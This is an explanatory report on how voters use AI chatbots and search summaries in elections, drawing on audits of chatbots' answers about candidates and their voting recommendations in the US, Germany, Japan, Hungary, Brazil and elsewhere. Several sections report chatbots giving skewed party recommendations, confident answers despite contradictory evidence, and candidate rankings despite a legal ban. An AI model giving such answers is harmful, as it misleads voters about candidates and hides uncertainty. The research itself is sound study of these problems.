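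Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed nothing. While the ranking was on, the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from news organisations, and users began following conservative activists. The researchers attribute the lack of change to users still following those activists after the ranking stopped. This may also be why an earlier experiment that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes, although people spent less time on the platforms.

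If social media had made elections more personal, leaders should matter more to the votes of people who follow politics online. *Personalization of politics between television and the internet* (Garzia, 2017) compared voters in Italy's 2013 election. Leader effects were dominant among people who watched a lot of television, but only "somewhat differentiated" among internet users. *The Personalization of Italian Politics between Television and the Internet*, a conference paper by Garzia on the same question, used national election surveys from 2001 to 2013. Each survey interviewed different people, so the paper could not track anyone who moved from television to the internet. Internet users in 2013 also read about politics on many kinds of website, not only social media.

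Authenticity is the trait that commentators most often say social media rewards. Kenny (2025) notes that the press, in covering the 2024 presidential election, gave Trump an advantage in authenticity and accused Harris of lacking it. Researchers don't all mean the same thing by the word. Valgarðsson (2024), in *The good politician*, says it originally meant being real and true to yourself, but in politics often means seeming like an ordinary person instead of a professional politician. A lifelong politician can be true to themselves, so a survey question about one sense may miss the other.

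Voters seem to value consistency. In *The Authentic A**hole*, Breitenstein, Kenny and colleagues described an invented politician to a national sample in Britain. Participants saw the politician as more authentic when he or she resisted political pressure and acted on a stated policy position, whether or not they agreed with the position. They were also more likely to vote for a politician they saw as authentic.

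The researchers varied the politician's consistency, which could have won votes for reasons other than authenticity. For example, participants may have thought that someone who stands firm would keep other promises, which is closer to integrity or reliability. Participants also read a description in a survey, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing politicians on social media makes people value authenticity more. Valgarðsson's own experiment varied the competence, integrity and authenticity of invented politicians in seven countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, but asked people whom they trusted, not whom they would vote for.

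Outside experiments, people may rate a politician as authentic because they already support that politician, a problem that also affects ratings of other traits. The questionnaire in *Perceiving politicians as true to themselves* measures how authentic people think a politician is, and its scores correlate highly with party loyalty and voting intention. High scores for Trump among his own voters would therefore not show that seeming authentic won him their votes.

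## How many voters ask AI about candidates, and what are they told?

Few Americans said they were asking a chatbot about the 2026 elections, but most come across AI summaries when they search. A chatbot gives information when someone asks for it, while a social media feed shows politicians to people who may not have been looking for them. An AI summary falls between the two, because people type a question into an ordinary search engine and the AI's text appears above the results.

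### People who ask and people who search

The best figure for the 2026 midterms comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 people from a randomly recruited panel between 12 and 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The survey ended 16 days before the vote, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot after that, for example while filling in a ballot.

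The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reports what these users were looking for in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the 427 people who used chatbots this way, 76 per cent wanted candidates' positions on issues, 65 per cent wanted information about their lives and careers, and 71 per cent were checking something they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The margin of error for this group is 5.7 points, so it is safest to say that people asked about policy at least as often as about the candidates themselves.

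Polls with broader questions give higher figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), from the newsletter caucusai, reports a May poll by Change Research that asked people how likely they were to use various sources to learn about candidates. Fifteen per cent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, and 58 per cent said very unlikely. The poll measured intentions six months before the vote, and Change Research recruited people through online adverts and text messages, which may reach too many people who are comfortable with new technology. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56 per cent of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44 per cent did so at least occasionally.

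There is less evidence for Britain. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) reports that a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen found increasing use of AI for political information, but gives no percentages.

Many more people see AI summaries in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of US adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 60 per cent said they read the summaries at all.

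| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green, 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| caucusai, 1,892 people weighted to match registered voters, May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, same February survey | Ever reading AI summaries above search results | 60% |
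| Eddy, US adults, August 2026 | Coming across AI summaries at least sometimes | 77% |

The last two figures cover searches on any subject. In the Change Research poll, 62 per cent of voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, but caucusai points out that nobody knew how many of those searches would bring up a summary. Early in the year, many did not. States United, an American pro-democracy group, was testing Google with election questions for *AI and Elections* (2026) when Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, and the new format had nine. Written summaries came back on a few days that month, and Google may have changed the format again since.

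When a summary does appear, some people may read nothing else. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that in March 2025 people who saw a summary clicked on links to other websites less often than people who did not. Part of the difference could arise because Google shows summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

caucusai argues that even a small group of chatbot users could decide a close election. Suppose 8 in every 100 voters ask a chatbot, and one candidate leads by a single point. Cancelling that lead takes a net switch of half a voter in every 100, or one in 16 of those who asked. That is a lot to expect from a few answers, especially as the people who ask tend to have made up their minds. Only 9 per cent of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15 per cent of those backing Democrats and 17 per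 cent of those backing Republicans. In Matthews' reanalysis of the priming studies, the people most open to priming were those without a settled party choice.

Chatbot use will probably grow. Among voters under 35, 21 per cent expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8 per cent of those over 65. The share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4 per cent in 1996 to 29 per cent in 2004.

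### How an answer is made

A chatbot's answer can affect a vote by leaving out a criterion, even if the voter's weights stay the same. The voter who gives policy and personality equal weight prefers candidate B, by 0.65 to 0.55, because B has the better personality. If a chatbot describes only the candidates' policies and the voter knows nothing else about them, the voter has no reason to rate one personality above the other. With both personalities rated 0.5, A scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and B scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the voter now chooses A. Written answers normally also leave out the candidates' faces and voices.

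The user's wording is the first thing that determines which criteria a chatbot's answer reflects. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, describes a voter in Georgia who asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. When it resisted answering directly, he told it to rely on the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger. That instruction made past performance the criterion, which left ChatGPT little basis for assessing any candidate who had never held office. After Claude declined to answer a Los Angeles Democrat's question, the voter asked instead for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, which made the chance of winning a criterion. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, warned that chatbots tend to frame candidates' views through the user's own.

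The second step is the model's memory. Developers train a language model on a large amount of text up to some date, and it can answer from what it learned without looking anything up. Politicians with long careers have more written about them, so memory probably favours incumbents and their records. It also goes out of date. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 3 September 2024, a typical answer from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running without web access, still treated Kamala Harris's nomination as unconfirmed, although she had been the nominee since August.

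Many chatbots now also search the web and draw on some of the pages they find. Which pages they use depends heavily on the question. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that models mostly cited government websites when answering questions about voting procedures, but news media when a question contained a disputed claim. States United found that chatbots relied most on Wikipedia for questions about who was running. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor contained 5.6 Wikipedia links on average, and almost none of the answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site. Wikipedia's editors normally write an article about a person only if published sources have covered that person in some depth, so a first-time candidate for a minor office often has no article.

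Developers' neutrality rules could push chatbots' answers towards policy and the factual record and away from character. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it trains the model to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". A chatbot can follow such a rule fairly easily on policy by setting two tax plans side by side. The rule is much harder to apply to the question of which candidate is more honest, where equal treatment may mean saying nothing. However, Anthropic's statement is about viewpoints and is not meant to rank criteria.

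Finally, the model's answer has to be short. A 225-word summary of nine candidates has room for 25 words on each, enough for a name, a party and a current job. That gives the voter little to go on besides party and incumbency.

### Traits and issues in 2024

Cen and colleagues ran the largest audit of models' answers about the candidates themselves. They wrote 573 questions about the 2024 presidential election and worded each one in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat" or asking for a concise answer. They sent most of these questions to 12 models every day from 23 July to 12 November. Four of the models could search the web.

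Some questions asked which candidate was the most trustworthy, competent or divisive. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it pointed to Donald Trump, Harris, Joe Biden, someone else or no clear choice. The models most commonly associated Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and often associated Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". These words describe integrity and warmth, and they favoured Harris. Few voters are likely to ask a chatbot for the most honourable candidate, but the same associations could affect its answers to ordinary questions.

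All three candidates got similar scores on "weak", although the press had written a great deal about Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues suspected that developers had set up a safeguard on the subject. Their scoring method would also produce similar scores if the models declined to answer, because it dropped the "unsure" score and rescaled the rest. If GPT-4o mini scored each candidate 0.1 and "unsure" 0.9, each candidate would end up with a third, the same as if the model had rated them equally weak.

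At least one model did have the information. When asked for recent stories about Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro once listed his age and health, classified documents found at his home, and the state of the economy. Asked the same question on another day, it began with his approval ratings and an investigation into his son. The researchers could not explain the change, because they had turned off the randomness that normally varies a model's wording and the model had no web access. Depending on the day, a voter would have read about Biden's competence and the economy or about his popularity and family.

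GPT models refused the questions about traits most often and Gemini models least often, with Claude in between. When the question stated the user's party or ethnicity, Gemini's answers changed most and GPT's least, with Claude again in between. The two findings may be connected, since refusals read much the same whoever is asking. Cen and colleagues measured the changes by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between the lists. This shows how much an answer changed, but not whether Democrats heard more about policy and Republicans more about character.

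Many models also refused to predict the winner, which left out a criterion that matters to people who don't want to waste their vote. The researchers worked out implied predictions from questions about exit polls. Suppose a model expects 60 per cent of all voters to give a certain answer, including 80 per cent of Harris voters and 30 per cent of Trump voters. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then

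0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.6,

so h is 0.6 and the model implicitly expects Harris to win. The real calculation also included Biden voters. The same model could imply a Harris victory on one question and a Trump victory on another, so there was no stable forecast behind the refusals.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, studied which issues and parties came up when people's questions were neutral. Before the 2024 European and US elections, they used automated browsers to put questions that named no party or politician to four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. In the American part, the chatbots rarely mentioned a politician or a party, but they always answered questions such as "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" Someone who asks this is practically asking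 how to weight the issues.

The study checked whether the lists leaned towards a party by using surveys of which issues matter more to each party's voters. On Google, 83 per cent of the issues mentioned were ones that matter more to Republicans, or 62 per cent when the economy was left out. The chatbots were more balanced. Issues that matter much more to Republicans came up almost twice as often as those that matter much more to Democrats, but Copilot had a slight Democratic lean that was not statistically significant, and there were only 77 American chatbot answers. The study did not test whether reading the lists changed anyone's priorities. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed moved users' priorities towards Republican issues, so an effect of this kind is possible.

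### The 2026 audits

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. Cen and colleagues tested only models released before July 2024, and they used APIs for software developers, where the safeguards can differ from those in the consumer apps. Their results show how some systems have behaved, but they are a poor guide to what a voter would read today.

One of the researchers on that project, Chara Podimata, is working on a new study with the political scientists Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, though Berinsky said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

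The completed 2026 audits mostly concern voting procedures. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the default consumer models of six developers in June, asking about topics such as postal voting and identification in ten states. In English, 71 per cent of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave the wrong election date. Only 55 per cent of the answers in Spanish were accurate and complete.

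These errors could stop someone from voting, but they don't favour one criterion over another. The audit also overstates the typical error rate, because the researchers chose several of the states for their recent changes in election law and asked each question only once. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of people who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

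In January and February 2026, States United asked ChatGPT and Google about elections in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors in 402 responses. A few months earlier, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 per cent of Google's had contained a factual error. But the lists of candidates were often incomplete.

| Office | Incomplete lists from ChatGPT | Incomplete lists from Google's summaries |
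|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

These percentages come from small samples. Together with the study's figures for each state, they are consistent with ChatGPT giving incomplete lists of candidates for governor 16 times out of 18, and Google 4 times out of 9. Every list for governor of Arizona was incomplete, compared with 44.4 per cent of those for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and others could still join the race. The problem is therefore most serious in primaries and should shrink by the general election, when the list of candidates is final and far shorter.

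Leaving a candidate off the list affects a voter who relies on it more than any change in criterion weights would, because the voter cannot score that candidate at all. The percentages count incomplete lists but do not identify the missing candidates. They may have been minor candidates, who are the least likely to have a Wikipedia article.

### Do well-known candidates have an advantage?

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI and persuasion, told *The New York Times* that current AI tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Velez also said that the tools were becoming more accurate, and that critics should consider what voters would do without them.

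The claim fits the way chatbots find their sources, and the incomplete lists are some evidence for it. Campaigns seem to believe it too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots prefer, such as bullet points. This doesn't show that the formats work, but the belief could change campaigns whether or not it is correct, much as parties chose leaders for their television manner.

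A study by Damião and colleagues suggests that press coverage only partly explains how often search engines and chatbots mention each political group. It compared those mentions with the group's share of news coverage, its standing in the polls and its previous results. In Europe, search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these measures would predict. There were signs that chatbots did the same, and that they also gave the Greens extra mentions. But these were mostly national parties, and all of them were far better known than a candidate for a county office.

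A fair test would also have to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of a candidate's strength. The candidates whom newspapers cover most are often those with the most money, experience and support, and a careful election guide written by people would give them more space too. Researchers could compare candidates for the same office who have similar support but different amounts of coverage, and count how many of each one's positions the chatbots report. The audits so far have not done this, so the claim about how much chatbots say remains a plausible expert judgement, though there is some support for the claim about which candidates they leave out.

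Chatbots might help little-known candidates more than older media did. Prior found that early television made incumbents familiar to less-educated voters but did not do the same for challengers. Rand gave an AI an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidate best matched his values, so the material included everyone who spoke, however little the press had written about them. Robert Siebelink, a Californian with 61 candidates for governor to consider, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which of them fitted his values. He ended up choosing between Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary, and Tom Steyer, a billionaire who had run for president, though he might well have reached the same two names without help.

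## Which criteria does an AI apply when it recommends a vote?

Many of the Americans who asked chatbots about the 2026 elections wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. Such suggestions depend on criteria for comparing candidates. Websites that give voting advice compare parties on policy alone, using a published rule. Chatbots have no published rule, so researchers infer their criteria by varying what they tell a chatbot about the voter and comparing its answers.

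### Websites that match voters on policy

A *voting advice application* is a website that matches users' answers on policy questions to party positions. The idea began as a paper questionnaire in the 1980s, and the websites are now popular across Europe, where voters often choose among many parties. According to *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025), people used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, created by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. That is about 37 uses for every 100 people who voted, though some people will have used it more than once.

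Before the election, each party says whether it agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral on each of a list of policy statements. Users respond to the same statements and can mark the ones that matter most to them. For each statement, a simple scoring rule gives a party 2 points if its answer matches the user's, 1 point if the answers are one step apart and none if they are opposites. Marked statements count double.

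Suppose a user agrees with three statements. Party A agrees with the first two and disagrees with the third, so it earns 4 points out of 6, or 67 per cent. Party B is neutral on the first, disagrees with the second and agrees with the third, so it earns 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. If the user marks the third statement as important, A has 4 points out of 8 and B has 5, so B leads. In the weighted-sum model, the website gives policy a weight of 1 and everything else, including competence and honesty, a weight of 0. Marking a statement as important only changes how the weight is divided among policies.

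Even a policy-only rule involves many choices. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found that seemingly small decisions about the questions, the measure of similarity and the weights can substantially change the recommendations on Smartvote, a Swiss site. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examines the spacing of the answer scale in Danish voting advice. Spacing can change which party is closer to a voter. Suppose a voter strongly agrees with two statements. Party P agrees with both, while party Q strongly agrees with one and is neutral on the other. If every step on the scale counts as 1, both parties are at a distance of 2. If only the step from "agree" to "neutral" counts as 2, P's distance is 2 and Q's is 3, so P is closer. If only the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as 2, P's distance is 4 and Q's is 3, so Q is closer.

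Users of these sites tend to be young, educated and interested in politics. Earlier studies cited by Zhu and colleagues found that users gain political knowledge and interest and are more likely to vote, though self-selection probably exaggerates these gains. The sites seem to have little effect on which party people choose. Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi tested chatbot versions on young voters without a party, who should be among the easiest to sway, and concluded in 2025 that the tools inform these voters but seldom sway them.

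Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to build their own voting-advice chatbot, which 331 people in Germany tried before the 2024 European election. Participants liked its simple language, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot affected votes. Its participants were also unusually engaged, since 88 per cent had already used the voting-advice website Wahl-O-Mat.

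### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested whether an ordinary language model could do the job of a voting advice application. It used a survey of people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had given their position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes against social services, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth) and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The researchers sent these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 voters and told it to reply only with the party each person should vote for.

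To judge the advice, they measured *policy congruence*, how closely a party's positions match the voter's own:

congruence with a party = −(sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

Perfect agreement scores 0, and disagreement makes the score more negative. The party positions came from a 2024 survey of political experts. In the following invented example, the voter rates the importance of taxes at 3, immigration at 5 and climate at 4.

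| | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 4 | 8 | 3 | |
| Party A | 5 | 5 | 2 | −22 |
| Party B | 8 | 9 | 8 | −37 |
| Party C | 4 | 7 | 5 | −13 |

Party A's score is −(3 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 4 × 1) = −22. If this person voted for B and Gemini recommended A, following the advice would raise congruence by 15 points but still leave it 9 points below the best choice, C. Atkinson and Saproza treated the party with the highest score as the recommendation of the "expert model", their stand-in for a conventional voting advice application.

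The party Gemini recommended matched the voter's policy views better than the party they had voted for in just over half of the sample, and worse in about 12 per cent. Most of the rest had already voted for the recommended party. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini and the expert model recommended the same party for just under 70 per cent of voters. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the same information, 85 per cent of voters got the same recommendation.

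The predicted gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Voting advice websites usually fail to reach both groups. They might not ask a chatbot either, and those who did would probably not state their views as numbers on three scales.

A gain over the actual vote is an easy test to pass, because the expert model always picks the party with the highest score and so can never do worse. Voters who chose a party for its leader, its record or a fourth issue could at best match the model on these three issues. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that a gain in congruence does not mean the voter would have been better off.

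The comparison with the expert model is fairer, and it showed a clear skew. Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29 per cent of voters, while the expert model recommended it to 19 or 20 per cent. About 15 per cent had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to about 2 per cent, and the expert model recommended it to 5 per cent.

The comparison is less certain because a high number on the tax question means more services and higher taxes in the original survey, but lower taxes in Gemini's instructions. The researchers reversed the survey answers to compare them with the expert ratings, but it is unclear from the article whether Gemini received the reversed version. If it did not, it would have misread everyone with a strong view on taxes, which might explain some of the missing recommendations for Die Linke. The high agreement with the expert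 model makes such a mix-up less likely.

### When the voter gives no policy views

Atkinson and Saproza remark that language models tend to approach voting as voting advice applications do, in terms of policy preferences and priorities. Their experiment cannot test this, because Gemini received only policy positions and their importance, and gave no reasons. Nor can it show how Gemini would respond if a voter added that the party's leader must be honest, or that the local member of parliament had saved a hospital.

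Atkinson and Saproza cite a study in which Leah von der Heyde and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 information about German voters, including their party loyalty. The model relied heavily on party loyalty to predict their votes. Predicting a vote is different from recommending one, but the result shows that language models can rely on non-policy information when they have it.

The largest experiment on recommendations is in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026). During the campaign for Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search. They varied the voter's gender, region and type of area, and included one left-leaning policy view, one right-leaning view or none. Policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, though views on economic questions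 had more moderate effects. Demographic differences shifted them by 0.5 to 7 points.

Policy clearly mattered more than demographics. But the prompts introduced the policy view with the words "The most important policy for me is", which cued the model on what to weigh. The profiles also left out candidates' character and record, so the experiment could not compare policy with either.

When the profile contained no policy view, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party 55 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66 per cent. The other three models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41 to 50 per cent of the time. The party's size, fame or time in office may explain these recommendations, but the experiment does not show which.

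People often ask chatbots for a recommendation without giving their own views. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), an audit by a Brazilian technology institute, put questions such as "Who is the best candidate for president?" to seven chatbots in March and May. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named Tarcísio de Freitas as the "strongest", citing his lead in the polls and an 82.5 per cent chance of winning on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It based its answer on his chances of winning, although the question was about who was best. Asked who would be best on crime, Grok pointed to Ronaldo Caiado's record of reducing violence at state level. Claude declined to name a best candidate, then described the field according to the polls.

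Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that in a test by the news agency AFP, ChatGPT described two politicians as the "technically" best options. That wording suggests competence, though the answer included no measure of it. Across these examples, the chatbots used chance of winning, past performance and perhaps competence, though the questions mentioned none of these criteria.

Chatbots can also disagree when a researcher sets the criterion. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) compared five chatbots' assessments of how well parties would govern Germany and the state of Saxony-Anhalt. xAI's SuperGrok rated the AfD as the most effective future government on nearly half of the economic and social indicators, relying mostly on the AfD's own material. The other four chatbots reached very different conclusions. A voter who cared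 only about results in office could therefore get opposite advice from two chatbots.

### Favourites among similar parties

Several parties often have similar policies, so something other than policy must determine which one a chatbot recommends. Gemini usually recommended a party on the same side of politics as the expert model's match, but often a different party. Most of the extra voters to whom it recommended the AfD were people the expert model had matched with the centre-right Christian Democrats or the pro-business Free Democrats. On the left, it recommended the centre-left Social Democrats to most of the voters the expert model had matched with Die Linke.

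One possible reason is that Gemini was not looking for the nearest party. Some political scientists think voters prefer parties that are firmly on their side of an issue, even if those parties are more extreme than they are. A simple version of this *directional* rule is

score = (voter's position − midpoint) × (party's position − midpoint).

On a scale from 1 to 11, a party's score is the voter's distance from the midpoint, 6, multiplied by the party's distance from it. For a voter at 8, a party at 8 scores 2 × 2 = 4 and a party at 11 scores 2 × 5 = 10, so the more extreme party wins. This could explain why the AI recommended the AfD to right-leaning voters. However, the same rule should have led it to recommend Die Linke to left-leaning voters, but it recommended the Social Democrats.

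Atkinson and Saproza also suggest that the AfD appears more often in the text Gemini learned from. This explanation fits both errors better, because the press has covered the AfD's rise heavily and the Social Democrats are a larger and better-known party than Die Linke. Nobody has tested it directly.

An audit by the Dutch Data Protection Authority found a similar pattern before the October 2025 election. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. Other parties, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA), hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The authority did not think the bias was deliberate and blamed "the way AI chatbots operate" (TRT World, *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased'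 in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*).

In Denmark, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an online candidate test. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a press release on the work, reports that models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, although the researchers had used answers from those parties' candidates.

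The Danish researchers also had the models answer the policy statements themselves, and every model's answers placed it at the centre or to the left. A model that simply recommended parties close to its own answers should not have favoured Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. The researchers gave the models no background information, so an app that searches the web might do better.

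Searching the web can also make models favour a particular party. In Japan, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in response to left-leaning views, although two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on several of the issues. According to Miyazaki and Hall, this happened because the Communist Party has a large, open website with its own newspaper, while major Japanese news organisations block the software that AI companies use to read the web. The newspaper looks like any other news site, and models often classified it as news media instead of party publicity.

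If so, how easily a machine can read a party's website has become a hidden criterion. But the evidence is mixed. The largest swings towards the Communists came from the two versions of Grok, which cited national newspapers more than any other type of source. The Communist Party's site was the second most cited domain for one version and the third for the other, so it may still have influenced them. Miyazaki and Hall did not test what the models would recommend if the blocked newspapers were open.

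Chatbots also get parties' positions wrong. *GermanPartiesQA*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, tested six commercial models on 418 statements from German voting advice applications. Atkinson and Saproza cite it as evidence that models have difficulty reproducing German parties' own stated positions. In the weighted-sum model, these mistakes are errors in the ratings, not the weights.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, looked more closely at such errors for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage explaining a party's position and asked what the position was. Then they removed the passage, made it vague, or added one that contradicted it. Other language models scored the answers for accuracy, impartiality and suitable caution. In the German test, the average score was 97 per cent with clear evidence, 86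 with none, 85 with vague evidence and 80 with contradictory evidence.

When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 never offered a position. Claude and Qwen usually noted that it was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93 per cent of the time, and Qwen's 79 per cent. When given contradictory passages about German parties, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first. A voter would see a confident answer and have no reason to suspect that the evidence conflicted.

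The models also softened parties' language, especially the AfD's, and the effect on the AfD lessened most when the researchers hid the party names. This matters for criteria other than policy because voters can judge a party's temperament from how it speaks. A summary can report the AfD's immigration policy accurately and still leave out the tone that would attract one voter and put off another. The size of the effect is uncertain because an automated step had already made the passages' language more intense, and some of the softening may only have reversed that. The judging models also agreed least on this measure.

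### Refusals, rankings and wasted votes

Some developers try to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. A Spanish study reported by UOC, an online university in Barcelona, found that ChatGPT made recommendations in 43 per cent of cases and Grok in 36 per cent, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90 per cent of the time. The chatbots recommended the Socialist Workers' Party most often in all four languages tested.

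A chatbot can decline to recommend a vote and still give advice. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, before Hungary's parliamentary election. It gave the chatbots sets of views that exactly matched the positions of particular parties, then asked whom to vote for, repeating each question ten times. Its report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), found that many answers began by declining to choose for the user, then analysed the parties in a way that favoured some of them.

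| Views in the prompt | ChatGPT picked the matching party | Gemini picked the matching party |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz, the governing party | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza, the main opposition party | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in only two of its ten answers to the Tisza-aligned voter, and suggested the small Democratic Coalition as the closest match in five. Most of its answers also included parties that were not running. Outdated information about Hungarian politics may explain why the chatbots missed Tisza, which had risen quickly since 2024, and included parties that had dropped out. When Liberties asked for percentage matches instead, the same views matched the Socialist party, MSZP, by 25 to 35 per cent in one answer and by 60 to 70 per cent in another, so the percentages could not have come from a fixed formula.

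Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* summarises the full study, which covered all five parties on the national ballot. The chatbots' answers contained almost nothing about tactical voting, local contests or possible coalitions. This is better evidence about the chatbots' own criteria than Atkinson and Saproza's experiment, because the chatbots could answer freely and the prompt asked which "party or candidate" to support. Still, the prompt listed policy views and included nothing about tactics or the voter's district, so it pointed towards policy.

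The advice to consider the Democratic Coalition could have led people to waste their votes. A party needed 5 per cent of the vote to win seats from its national list, and polls consistently indicated that the Coalition had no significant chance of reaching that. Liberties does not claim that the chatbots affected the result, and they are unlikely to have done so, because Tisza won a two-thirds majority.

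Brazil's electoral court banned AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even at the user's request. ITS Rio audited seven chatbots in March, before the rule was published, and again in May. The average share of answers with some form of ranking rose from 66 to 78 per cent. The rise came entirely from Meta AI, which went from 0 to 100 per cent after Meta replaced its model in April. The average for the other six fell slightly, from about 77 to 74 per cent.

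These figures are based on about a dozen answers per chatbot, so Claude's rise from 17 to 55 per cent represents only about four more answers. The audit also counted any ordering of the candidates as a ranking, even by poll standing, so an answer can break the rule without expressing a preference. Such answers still favour some candidates, because the lists concentrated on those doing well and rarely mentioned those with little support. The problem seems to have continued. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* reports that the campaign group Ekō later found four major chatbots recommending candidates.

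### Is a policy match enough?

There is a case for AI matching voters to candidates on policy and leaving voters to judge character themselves. Heavy television viewers who knew little about politics favored candidates who looked competent, and a list of policy positions could give such voters a better basis for their choice. Voters can often form their own impression of a candidate's manner, but few have time to read every manifesto. Policy is also easier to check than character. Cen and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline to apply words such as "ethical" and "incompetent" to candidates than words such as "popular" and "divisive".

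The argument against choosing a party on policy alone is that it can promise what a voter wants and be too corrupt or disorganised to deliver it. Zhu and colleagues note that voting advice applications may fail to help users assess candidates' trustworthiness, and that some critics think the tools treat citizens as "policy shoppers".

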